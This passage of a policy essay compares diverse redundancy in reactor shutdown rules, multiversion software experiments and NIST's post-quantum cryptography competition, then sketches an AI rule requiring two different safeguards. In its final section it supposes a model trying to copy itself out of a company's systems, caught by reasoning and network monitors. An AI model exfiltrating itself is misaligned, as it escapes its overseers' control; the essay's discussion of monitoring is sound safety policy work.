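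One of the NRC's general design criteria requires two independent systems "of different design principles" for controlling the nuclear reaction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a broader revision in July 2026, which would let applicants justify departures from these criteria in their licence application without asking for an exemption. The commission expected to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

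The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the change, but its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) warns that removing prescriptive requirements could create new weaknesses. The committee also points out that the rules on failed shutdowns reflect experience with water-cooled reactors, and that meeting them may not be enough to protect other designs. A list of required differences can become outdated, just as a required technique can, because it records how earlier systems failed.

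### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Anyone who requires different software hopes that separately written programs will fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

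Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Although the students had not copied each other, they had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and sometimes made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

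Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and any program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two such programs would fail together on one input in a million if their failures were independent, but they fail together on one in 10,000 because both fail only on hard inputs.

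Diversity can still be useful when failures are not independent. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton used the experiment's data to estimate the reliability of three programs that vote on each answer. The group was about 45 times as reliable as a single program, compared with more than 800 times if failures had been independent. Hatton doubted that the same money could make one program 45 times better. In a 1990 reply to critics, Knight and Leveson said that they had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, and had not claimed that using several versions brings no benefit.

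Requiring people to use different methods may help more than only having them work separately. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one development method are easy for the other. The 27 students worked from one specification, and nobody told them to use different methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about separate teams than about deliberately different techniques. Its programs were also small, and a mistake in the specification would have affected all of them, however they were written.

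### Encryption that rests on different problems

Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of mathematical problems such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, which would expose most of the internet's secure traffic at once. In 2016 NIST invited researchers anywhere to propose replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 into the first round.

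The candidates came from several branches of mathematics. Some hide a secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the point nearest to a given position is very hard. Others add random errors to a coded message, and only the holder of the key can remove them. NIST wanted more than one kind because nobody can prove that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers instead come to trust a problem after many capable people have failed to solve it.

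| Algorithm | Use | Source of its difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on a secret key | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Digital signatures | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Digital signatures | Hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly | Standard since August 2024 |
| HQC | Agreeing on a secret key | Error-correcting codes | Chosen in March 2025 |
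| Rainbow | Digital signatures | Systems of quadratic equations | Broken in 2022 |
| SIKE | Agreeing on a secret key | Maps between elliptic curves | Broken in 2022 |

Two of the candidates were broken late in the process. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures when Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) showed how to recover the secret key for one of its parameter sets in an average of 53 hours. NIST advanced SIKE to a further round in early July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Rainbow's underlying method had been public since 2005 and SIKE's since 2011, so years without a successful attack had given false reassurance in both cases.

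The competition exposed these faults before either algorithm became a standard. NIST set target security levels and compared the candidates' speed and key sizes, but it let the designers choose the mathematics. The designs were public, and researchers could build their reputations by breaking one. After judging these different methods by their results, NIST wrote a prescriptive standard that specified exact algorithms, because two computers can only communicate securely if they use the same one.

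The signature standards rest on both lattices and hash functions, but the only new standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, rests on lattices and had no backup. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve some lattice problems, though not the exact ones behind ML-KEM. Other researchers found an error in it within about a week. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup based on different mathematics, and told organisations to continue moving to ML-KEM in the meantime. It planned to publish a draft HQC standard about a year later and the final one in 2027.

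HQC protects less as a backup than a reactor's second shutdown system does, because NIST does not require anyone to run it alongside ML-KEM. If someone broke ML-KEM, an attacker who had recorded messages protected by it could read them, even after everyone had switched to HQC. Companies that want protection now can derive one key from two algorithms, so that an attacker has to break both. Similarly, a reserve method for AI safety helps if people discover a fault before it does irreversible harm, but otherwise the second method has to be running already.

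### The price of a second method

Both bodies accepted extra cost and complexity. Reactor owners have to buy and maintain more equipment, and a second system can activate when it should not. If the main and backup systems can send conflicting commands to the same valve, engineers must decide which takes priority. The NRC reduces the expense by accepting backups that do not meet its full standards for safety equipment, provided they are good enough for the job. An operator's manual action can also count as a backup if there is time for it. HQC needs roughly four times as much data as ML-KEM to agree on a key at the lowest security level, and software companies will have to maintain and test both.

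Scrutiny is harder to get, because few people in the world can judge a new encryption method, and 69 candidates divided their attention. A method that only a handful of specialists study may look strong because nobody has looked hard enough for its flaws. NIST dealt with this by taking eight years to reach its first standards and discarding most candidates along the way. It also chose HQC as a backup over two other code-based algorithms, which suggests it saw limited value in further alternatives of the same kind.

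If a system requires both a strong lock and a weak one, the weak lock costs money but usually doesn't make the system less secure. If users may choose either, some will choose the weak one. Similarly, a rule that makes AI developers add a poorly examined safeguard to a familiar one carries less risk than a rule that accepts it as a substitute, but the first rule also prevents developers from dropping the familiar safeguard.

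### What an AI rule would have to specify

An equivalent rule for AI would first have to name the function that needs a backup, as the 1984 rule does. It could require a company to have two different ways to detect and stop a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. An examiner could check that requirement, but "use diverse safety methods" would be too vague. To comply, the company might have one monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and another that watches network traffic and can cut the connection.

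The rule would also have to say what must differ. Two monitors trained from the same model on the same data resemble the trip units that the NRC rejected, even if they have different names. Buying the second monitor from another company may not be enough either. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

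A regulator could avoid much of the argument over definitions by setting a limit on joint failures. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, a 2% limit on joint misses would require their failures to be nearly independent, and the regulator would not have to name a technique. However, checking compliance would require a large and varied test. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 200 random cases would have revealed a coincident failure only about one time in five, and random cases are easier to generate than the attacks a capable adversary would invent.

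It would also matter whether the duty to use different methods fell on each developer or on the industry. A developer can layer two safeguards, as a reactor owner does. But the chance that all five developers in the earlier calculation fail together depends on what they share, and no developer controls what its rivals do. A government could hardly order the fifth company to use an unusual method just because the other four use the same one. It could instead copy NIST by inviting different alignment methods, paying people to attack them, and keeping a tested alternative ready. This would be harder than in cryptography, where a successful attack is usually easy to verify and everyone agrees on what counts as one.

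The rule would also need exemptions, or it would require a second safeguard against failures that hardly matter. The NRC's current policy is a useful precedent because it ties the burden of proof to the risk. Similarly, a developer could omit the second safeguard for an AI model in a sealed environment if a failure there could do little harm.

No government appears to have proposed such a requirement for alignment methods. ARI's plan to have the government assign each developer a second verifier comes close, but it does not require the two verifiers to use different tests. Researchers have begun some of the technical work that a rule would need. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. A regulator could use such a comparison to choose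 which pairs of safeguards to test together, but it would still have to measure how often the safeguards in each pair fail on the same cases.
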